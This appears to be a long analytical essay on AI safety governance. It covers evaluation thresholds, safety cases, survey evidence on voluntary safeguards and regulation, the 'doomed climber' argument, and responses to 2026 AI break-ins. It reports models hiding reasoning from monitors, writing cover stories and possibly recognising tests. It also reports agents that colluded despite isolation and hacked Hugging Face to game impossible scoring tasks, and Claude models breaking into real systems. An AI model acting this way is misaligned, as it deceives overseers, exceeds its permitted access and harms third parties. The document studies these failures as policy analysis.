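An evaluation can stop a release only if someone has fixed the threshold before seeing the result. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that speed up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version gave the baseline only as "historical rates", although the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have crossed the original threshold, but under the later wording the company could argue about which period to use as the baseline. Developers do need to correct badly chosen thresholds, and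 they could do so while still being bound by them if each correction applied only to models they had not yet tested.

The test must also be able to detect the danger. Good results are harder to interpret than poor ones, which are usually informative because a model that deceives its testers has shown that it can. GPT-6.2 Astra may have met OpenAI's standards because it is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, or partly because it is better at recognising a test. The second possibility becomes more serious as models improve. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A developer that treats the absence of bad results as proof of safety will therefore tend to approve the models that are best at hiding their faults.

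One response is to put the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers use the term without following the method. An aircraft engine is safe because its makers reduced risks at every stage of design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly rest on testers having found nothing wrong with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can become "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

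OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Refusing to continue costs less at that point because the company has spent less on the model and can still change its training. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a document that a company both writes and approves can still be paper safety.

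Even a valid test of a fixed threshold achieves little if the person who reads the result has strong reasons to ignore it. At OpenAI, the leaders who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation are also responsible for the company's revenue. They still refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so this conflict of interest does not always decide the outcome. But it makes refusals least likely when they would cost the company the most, such as when a rival is ahead.

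Moving the decision outside the company changes the incentives without removing them. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. A government doesn't lose sales when it refuses a release, but it may want the model for its own armed forces or fear falling behind another country. An official who would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a useful product might err the other way and refuse models that would do far more good than harm. The best person to decide is probably someone whose pay, budget and reputation depend on being right, whether the answer is yes or no.

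Companies could also make refusal easier by agreeing to refuse together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and says its own pauses weakened its competitive position. If every developer stopped at the same threshold, none would fall behind by stopping. The proposal does not yet set the first threshold or the requirements for passing it.

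## Whether company safeguards weaken public demand for stronger limits

P4, the premise that a safety measure makes an attainable stronger check less likely, requires someone, such as a voter, campaigner or official, to lose interest in that check. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies' safeguards have this effect, but researchers have run closely comparable studies on firms that promise to cut plastic waste or protect bees.

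### Experiments on environmental promises

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked whether firms can avert strict laws by adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments on voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon. Participants considered environmental proposals such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers varied how many companies in an industry had joined a voluntary programme and how much those companies had agreed to do.

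Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. According to a summary from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the chance that the pro-regulation side would dominate fell to as little as 16% when a whole industry adopted undemanding measures, and to 4% when it adopted demanding ones. These figures do not measure how far any one person's opinion moved. The summary suggests that participation matters so much because a programme that covers a whole industry is a real substitute for a law. If only half the supermarkets cut their packaging, a law could still cut packaging at the other half.

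Frontier AI seems to resemble the industry-wide case, since most of the best-known developers have published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that these frameworks commit developers to fairly little, but the frameworks could still weaken demand for a law if the experimental result applies to AI.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate action can have the opposite effect. They studied contested practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and began with two rival hypotheses. People who hear that companies have changed their ways might conclude that no law is necessary, or they might realise for the first time that the issue needs one. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that such announcements can increase support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on a person's politics.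 The increase was moderate and strongest among conservatives, according to a summary by Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*

The two results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require all companies to do what some already did, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programme. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, which strengthens the case for a law against cages but does little for a ban on eggs. Safety frameworks could likewise increase support for a law requiring them and reduce support for a moratorium.

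### Later tests found smaller effects

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies' promises. In one, only some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Reading them had no statistically significant effect on support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. It improved people's opinion of the company's morals and credibility, but did not make the company more persuasive when it took a position on the law.

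For the other experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions that should have made opinions easy to move. They asked about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because most people know little about the issue and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on it. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, along with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth and some arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

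This small change was the net result of two larger influences that roughly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. The balance could easily be different for AI. A developer that publishes its safeguards while lobbying against a bill would reassure people that the problem is being solved, but would not lead them to think it was less likely to oppose a law.

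Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment about an entire industry taking part in voluntary measures. They found no effect in the full sample. Among people who had evidently absorbed the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant drop. This replication is the best reason to doubt that voluntary measures have a large effect on ordinary voters' support for regulation.

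Swiss evidence is mostly consistent with this. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 people about plastic packaging or car emissions. Some read a neutral text, others read a favourable account of companies' voluntary measures, and a third group read that account followed by an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record. The accusation lowered people's rating of the voluntary measures by 0.68 on a seven-point scale, but neither the accusation nor the favourable account changed support for new laws much.

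Responses differed between groups in a way that matters for P4. People on the left, and people who cared strongly about the environment, became less supportive of government action after reading about the voluntary measures. People on the right became slightly more supportive, though not significantly so. Subgroup comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment, but the pattern is worrying for campaigners because it suggests that company promises may do most to calm the people who would otherwise campaign. In an earlier study, listed among the publications of the Swiss research programme NRP 73, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer concluded that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what firms do abroad.

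*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) uses a more realistic measure of support. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer did not reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for the law, and may have increased support slightly. A repeat of the experiment in Britain had similar results. But investing their own money might make people feel more committed to the cause than reading about a company's promise would.

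Together, these studies suggest that a large shift among voters is unlikely. There is less evidence about activists and officials, since only Malhotra and colleagues tested those groups. Kim and colleagues note that they cannot determine from their experiments whether voluntary efforts make companies more persuasive lobbyists, or lead activists to campaign against individual firms instead of for new laws. Dana and Nadler describe activists who had already switched to campaigning against firms because they thought legislation was too slow and too easy to block.

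Governments can also lose the ability to regulate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers whether insurers could regulate frontier developers, warns that effective private regulation might slow the development of government expertise. A government that leaves testing to companies may not have enough trained testers when voters demand a law. But the article also argues that private rules work better under a constant threat of government intervention. If so, public demand for a law helps keep voluntary safeguards strict.

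### What American voters choose

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, just after Fable 5 went on sale. In most questions, people had to choose between mandatory standards and a ban. The standards would require companies to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, including bioweapons and loss of human control. The ban would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

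| Subject | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Advanced AI | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Advanced AI | Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| Advanced AI | Required or voluntary government review | 65% to 22% |
| Advanced AI | Government-led or company-led standards | 62% to 24% |
| Local data centres | Ban or no AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% |
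| Local data centres | Mandatory safeguards or a ban | 47% to 38% |

Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative to a ban included safeguards. The ban's wording was the same both times, so the change in the alternative probably explains most of the drop. However, the safeguards included job protections such as worker retraining, so some people may have chosen the alternative for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

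About a fifth of voters, then, would oppose an unregulated data centre but accept a regulated one. This resembles what critics of safety work fear, because the safeguards lead some opponents of building to tolerate it. But the safeguards in the question were mandatory, and nobody asked these voters whether a developer's own classifiers or safety framework would satisfy them. The comparison shows that a law can draw support away from a stricter one, but not whether voluntary measures draw support away from law.

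Mandatory standards are themselves a stronger check, so someone who moves from supporting a ban to supporting them has accepted a weaker limit but still wants an enforceable one. For P4 to be true of voluntary safeguards, people would have to move from supporting a ban or mandatory standards to leaving the decision with the company. Only 24% preferred company-led standards to government-led ones, and only 22% preferred voluntary review.

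The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research and polling, but its report leans toward binding rules. The title calls their supporters "the AI safety majority", and the report's account of the policy debate gives the case for regulation about twice as much space as the case against. The results fit that position, since mandatory standards were more popular than either a ban or no regulation. Participants came from opt-in online panels. The margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, is far too small to reverse a result of 66% to 21%, but the wording could have a large effect. For instance, offering "no regulation" as the alternative to standards presents the opposing side in its least attractive form.

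Wording also affects how many people seem to want a moratorium. Although only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory standards, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. If no company can do so, that condition would amount to a moratorium on the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, so the 82% figure probably overstates support. But many voters who reject a ban might still support a standard strict enough to stop development for years.

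### Displacement or a settled preference

The fall in support for a ban may mean that many people were ready to stop AI development until someone offered them a more comfortable option. Or it may mean that they wanted regulated development all along and chose the ban only when the alternative was no rules at all.

The second reading is simpler. A voter who likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation and then standards over the ban, without changing their mind. Voters like this are enough to produce the whole pattern in the table. The institute concludes much the same, writing that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

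Even so, such a voter can help to defeat a ban. The voter supports a temporary ban if the legislature considers nothing else, but abandons it if someone also introduces a bill on standards. People who think only a ban would be adequate then lose an ally, although the voter gets their own preferred policy. Luxemburg would recognise the complaint, but she could not fairly say that anyone had deceived this voter.

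A company could exploit the same preferences by proposing mild standards whenever a ban looked likely. The result would depend on how strict those standards were. A law requiring developers to prove they could control a model before training it would give the voter a real limit, but if the law only required them to publish a framework, they could go on releasing models much as before, and the voter might not notice the difference for some time.

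A voluntary safeguard could weaken demand for stronger limits only if voters mistook it for the standards they wanted, or thought it made those standards less urgent. Preference polls are better at detecting the mistake than the loss of urgency. Someone may tell a pollster that government should set the rules but never raise the issue with a legislator, because the companies seem to be handling the problem. P4 could therefore be true even if support for regulation stays at 78%.

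### Trust in the companies

Voters who distrust AI companies are unlikely to mistake company safeguards for law, and few Americans trust the companies' motives. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June, while the government and Anthropic were in open dispute over Fable 5. Only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulating AI were meant mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they were meant mainly to benefit the companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* also reports that 15% saw both motives equally and 33% said they did not know enough to judge.

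About four in five respondents supported giving the government power to block the release of a risky AI system. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, about 15% wanted the company to have it, and the rest were unsure. But only 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. Another 14% trusted Anthropic more, and most people chose neither.

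In an earlier Verasight poll, however, 43% said that the companies developing AI should be primarily responsible for its safety, ahead of the government (28%) and an independent body (26%). This is compatible with the June results. We expect an airline to maintain its aircraft, but we also want someone else to be able to ground them. Someone who thinks the same way about AI would welcome Fable 5's classifiers and still support a law requiring approval.

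Distrust of companies is less consistent elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (safety or innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). The researchers could then estimate how much each feature mattered from how often people chose proposals that had it.

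Across seven countries, people chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but government rules over firms' own rules by only about 3. People in Germany, China, Britain and the United States preferred government rules, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms' rules. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two.

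The 3-point gap is much smaller than the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24%, but the two surveys measured different things. The institute asked directly who should lead on standards. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people complete proposals, all for some kind of regulation, and who wrote the rule was one of three features. Their question said only that technology firms would be "developing the proposed regulation", not whether it would be voluntary. Still, if people care much more about a rule's aim than about who wrote it, a strict-sounding rule written by the industry could satisfy many of them. On this evidence, people would probably prefer a safety rule from technology firms to an innovation rule from a government.

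Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation and more strongly preferred safety to innovation. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trust AI itself may be less willing to support government intervention. These are correlations, but they suggest how safeguards could reduce demand for law even among people who think poorly of the companies. Someone might use Fable 5 every day without trouble, come to regard AI as safe, and lose interest in regulating it while still believing that Anthropic acts mainly for its own benefit.

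So far, company safeguards have not convinced most of the public that AI is regulated enough. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, even though companies had been publishing safety frameworks for more than two years. Demand for regulation might have been even higher without those frameworks, but it was still widespread.

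### The experiment that is missing

To test P4 on public opinion, researchers would need to tell people about real company safeguards and then ask them about binding rules. They could adapt the method of Kim and colleagues, assigning people at random to read one of several short and accurate texts:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | A neutral description of how people use AI |
| One company | Fable 5's classifiers and how well they held up in testing |
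| Whole industry | The safety frameworks that 12 developers have published |
| Industry with criticism | The same text, plus Zhu's findings about weakened commitments |
| Refusal | OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |

Participants would then rate their support for mandatory standards, required approval before release and a temporary ban. If support for all three fell in the whole-industry group, that would be the first direct evidence for P4. If support for the ban fell but support for mandatory standards rose, safeguards would be shifting support towards a moderate law, as the contrast between Malhotra's results and Dana and Nadler's suggests. The refusal text could lower or raise support, because some people would conclude that OpenAI can be trusted to stop, and others would agree with Jackson that a private company should not make the decision.

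The study would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Kim and colleagues' 3-point change, which was about a seventh of a standard deviation. If researchers asked a yes-or-no question about a policy that 80% of people already support, they would need nearly 3,000 in each group to detect a fall of three points. They would do better to make people choose between policies with realistic drawbacks, or to ask how important the issue is to them compared with other issues.

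Researchers should also measure what people do, for example by offering participants a chance to donate to a campaign for required approval or to write to a legislator. They could repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasts. They could also tell half of each group which dangers the safeguards do not cover, such as a model that acts against its developer's wishes. If that information restored support for a law, people would have been reassured mainly because they thought the safeguards covered more than they do, and better public information might be enough to prevent the effect.

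The same experiment would be harder to run on legislators' staff and members of AI safety groups, but more informative. Most voters will never think much about AI policy, and a two-point shift in their opinions would rarely decide whether a bill passes. But a few dozen committee staff could stop a bill from being written if they came to think that the companies were handling the problem adequately.

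## Whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones

A safeguard could also make a stronger check less likely by preventing the accident that would have led people to demand one. This could happen even if nobody trusted the company or knew about the safeguard. Three philosophers defend a related but broader claim, that safety measures will make the first serious failure of AI more destructive.

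### The doomed climber

In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. She is four feet above the ground when she asks you for chalk, which will help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Falling now will break a few bones, but falling from higher up may kill her, so you should refuse to give her the chalk.

They think safety measures may do for AI what chalk does for the climber. Their argument has four premises:

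- Certain Failure: An AI safety failure will occur.
- Getting Worse: The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Comparison: We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
- Common Decency: If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would also work. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not help anyone build more dangerous instruments.

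This argument assumes less than P1 to P4 do. Safety measures don't have to reassure voters or customers; they only have to delay failure while AI becomes more powerful. But the climber analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is. A climber with broken bones has to stop, whereas AI developers can continue after a failure unless a company, court or government stops them. If nobody does, AI will become more powerful anyway and can fail again, and refusing the safety measures will only have added an earlier disaster.

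The argument also covers only measures that let development continue. In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the argument leaves out pausing, which the reader considered the main measure safety advocates want. Pausing makes the Comparison premise false, because AI stops becoming more powerful while the pause lasts.

### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call Optimism, Mitigation and Holism.

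Optimists reject Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmer who writes the safety code or the switch that cuts the power (Bottlenecking). Safety also requires great precision, while a powerful system can do harm almost at random (the Perfection Barrier). And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will vary, and a short lapse could be disastrous (Equilibrium Fluctuation).

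Bottlenecking is a good reason to expect that some risk will always remain, but how much remains matters. Suppose the chance of a failure is 1% in the first year. If it halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens stays below 2%, whereas if it stays at 1%, the chance of a failure within a century is 63%. Any fixed minimum risk makes failure certain eventually, but at 0.01% a year the average wait would be 10,000 years, and people could do a lot in that time, including deciding to stop.

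The Perfection Barrier is less convincing when a developer has a crude option, such as canceling a training run, that requires little precision. Equilibrium Fluctuation is harder to dismiss because developers release new models every few months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation could make the date of a failure less predictable, which is dangerous if damage grows quickly over time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 5 causes 25 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come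 in year 2 or year 8, the average damage is 34. But if the mitigation that made the date less predictable also halved the damage, the average would be 17.

So mitigation can still be worthwhile, and Cappelen and colleagues partly accept this. They say it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall. Some AI safety work is more like a net, which limits the harm from a fall, than like chalk, which helps her climb. When Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to fix flaws in their software, they reduced the damage that any model could do by exploiting them. Mitigation is the best of the three replies for work of this kind.

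Holists think safety measures should not be judged by the first failure alone. Some argue that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this is too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that the harms will outweigh the benefits.

Other Holists expect people to learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The paper's reply is that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This is unconvincing, because what people learn from one climb can change how they approach the next. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider whether a bad fall would end all climbing permanently while a mild one would not. They find this idea somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. If it were true, it would reverse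 their conclusion, because safety measures would lead to the one failure serious enough to make people stop.

The last version of Holism involves a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Obviously you should save the village, even though this makes the first disaster worse.

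Cappelen and colleagues answer that later AI disasters are not certain, and that the destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town. They also suggest that safety measures could bring the final disaster forward: "If AI seems safe, it will attract additional funding," and more funding means faster progress. This is close to P1 and P2, but they offer it only as a possibility and conclude that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated. Their point about the village also means the argument depends on how people respond to a small disaster.

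### How likely restraint has to be

A simple example shows how much the outcome depends on the response to a small failure. Suppose a small failure does 10 units of harm and a large one does 1,000. Safety work prevents the small failure and has probability *s* of also preventing the large one. Without safety work, the small failure happens and has probability *q* of leading to restraint that prevents the large one.

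The expected harm is 1,000 × (1 − *s*) with safety work and 10 + 1,000 × (1 − *q*) without it. Withholding safety work is therefore better only if *q* exceeds *s* by more than 0.01.

| *q* | *s* | Expected cost without safety work | Expected cost with safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 960 | 800 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 810 | 800 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 710 | 800 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 710 | 600 |

The 0.01 is the cost of the small failure divided by the cost of the large one. If the large failure cost a million, *q* would have to exceed *s* by only 0.00001, so the exact cost of the small failure hardly matters when the large one is so much worse. People who agree about all the costs can still disagree about safety work if they disagree about *q* and *s*.

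In the climber's case, *s* is 0 because chalk cannot prevent the fall, and *q* is 1 because broken bones end the climb. Someone who thinks safety work cannot prevent a catastrophe would prefer the small failure if *q* were even slightly above 1%. Someone who gives safety work a 20% chance of success would prefer the small failure only if *q* were above 21%.

The example assumes that safety work prevents every small failure, and with it any chance of a warning, which counts against safety work. Suppose it prevents only half of them, with *q* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.2. The probability that a small failure occurs and leads to restraint is then 0.15. The large failure happens only if both safety work and restraint fail to prevent it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The expected harm is 685 with safety work, including 5 for the small failure, and 710 without it, so safety work is the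 better choice even though *q* is well above *s*.

The arithmetic also leaves out whether it is right to let people be harmed. It counts the small failure as a harm of 10, although the victims never agreed to suffer for the sake of a warning. A doctor who withheld a vaccine so that an outbreak would frighten the public into accepting stricter health laws would be acting wrongly, even if the laws later saved more people. The doctor would be allowing certain harm for a benefit that depended on what legislators did.

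### Crises, accidents and job losses

Luxemburg thought that capitalism's crises would open the way to political change, so she would presumably have put *q* quite high for an economic crisis. But she did not want workers to suffer, and she did not propose withholding reforms to bring a crisis closer. She wanted to use the struggle for reforms to prepare workers to act, which would raise *q*. The Prussian evidence that union activity won the socialists votes suggests that this preparation mattered.

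Cappelen and Hawthorne, this time writing with Simon Goldstein, made a proposal about AI accidents that partly resembles Luxemburg's. They argued that preventing accidents might lower the chance of a ban on research that makes AI more capable. They recommended "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to win such a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) criticise this proposal in *Automation and its Discontents*. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that the strategy would work. If a malfunction killed a few people, companies could call it a technical fault and promise to fix it, while a much larger accident might come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no accident that serves as a warning, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful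 enough to succeed.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want to put more effort into turning an accident that has already happened into effective policy. This largely answers the ethical objection and makes the proposal compatible with safety work, because an advocate can draft a law in advance and still do everything possible to prevent the accident. But it does not answer the worry that the warning may never come.

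Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on job losses. They expect rapid automation to anger workers in many countries at once, and think labour movements could turn that anger into demands for an international ban on frontier AI research. Widespread unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident is, and unions already know how to organise large numbers of people. Gradual job losses might not provoke much resistance, so they suggest that advocates might, for a time, have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

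Here they disagree with Luxemburg. They ask in a footnote whether socialists should oppose reforms that might pacify workers, and Luxemburg's answer was no. Their own strategy also has some of the faults they find in accident leveraging. It lets people suffer for an uncertain political gain. They admit this is ethically dubious, but argue that society generally considers losses from automation legitimate. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements and make more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Workers would also have little reason to trust allies who had helped put them out of work.

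Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in nineteenth-century England but failed to stop its spread. New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol, under a law that came partly from worries about automation, but this is a small exception. A ban in Europe might not affect the United States or China. AI also becomes harder to withdraw as businesses come to depend on it, so faster automation could make a ban less likely even as it increased support for one.

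### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody seems to have died, so these incidents were far below Cappelen and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 deaths. But they were the kind of small failure that might bring restraint, and what has happened since gives some evidence about *q*.

The best-documented case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR sent two staff to investigate, along with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined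 the attack.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly took part.

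Earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

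Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

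Developers test hacking ability partly to find out how dangerous a model is, so the small failures in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened during a kind of safety work. An evaluation can cause the sort of accident that, according to the climber argument, safety measures should prevent. These cases are therefore hard to describe as a choice between safety work and small failures.

### The response to the break-ins

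OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and paused some of its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework. The attack may have made the company more willing to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

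A week after the announcement, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers one of the reasons the letter won so much support (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their main concern was that AI might soon do all the work of AI research, so the attack was not the letter's only cause. But the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that the attack demonstrated the same risks.

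Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Altman about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he also ordered a forensic investigation. By November, the technology magazine Information Age was reporting that the government planned a crackdown on AI.

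California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun investigating the company after the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta says this makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

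OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. Bonta himself described the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), which suggests that one court order against one company would not solve the problem.

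A court order would be a stronger check, because OpenAI could not lift it alone. But the case has just begun, and Bonta may lose or settle for less. At least eight states had also already sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, so the break-ins are not the only reason officials have become more willing to act against the company.

No government has responded to the break-ins with a moratorium. Members of Congress have proposed new powers over frontier AI, but Congress had not passed any by early December. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, which has largely resisted binding rules, sees slowing down as a threat in itself. A Treasury official explained, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". OpenAI went on to launch new flagship models in September and November.

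This record suggests that *q* is low for failures that kill nobody, at least over a few months. The incidents brought short pauses, a petition and a lawsuit, but nothing yet that would clearly prevent a catastrophe. The record is weaker evidence about a failure that killed hundreds of people, which would be much harder to describe as a fault in a test. A legislature can also take years to act on an accident. On the other hand, people could get used to a long series of harmless incidents, and each new one would then have less effect.

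### Why a warning might not slow a race

The official's reasoning resembles a theoretical argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models AI development as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms all the competitors. In a simplified version, winning is worth *W*, a disaster harms each competitor by *D*, and the chance of a disaster is *p* whoever wins. The winner can expect *W* − *pD* and the loser −*pD*. The advantage of winning is *W* however large *D* is, so an accident that convinces everyone a disaster would be worse than they thought does not change that advantage.

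An accident could even speed up the race if each competitor thinks it is more careful than the others. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 5% if it wins and 10% if its rival does. If *W* is the benefit of winning apart from any disaster, and *D* is the harm a disaster would do, the advantage of winning is *W* + 0.05*D*. An accident that raises the developer's estimate of *D* therefore gives it more reason to race. This is a realistic worry because many people at frontier developers believe that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones.

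OpenAI's pause after the attack shows that the model omits some reasons a company may stop even if stopping helps a rival. A company may fear another breach, a lawsuit or the loss of its staff. The model also includes one kind of effective warning, a disaster severe enough that governments change what competitors gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for damage. California's demand for OpenAI's profits would change those incentives on a small scale if it succeeded.

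### Investigation and disclosure

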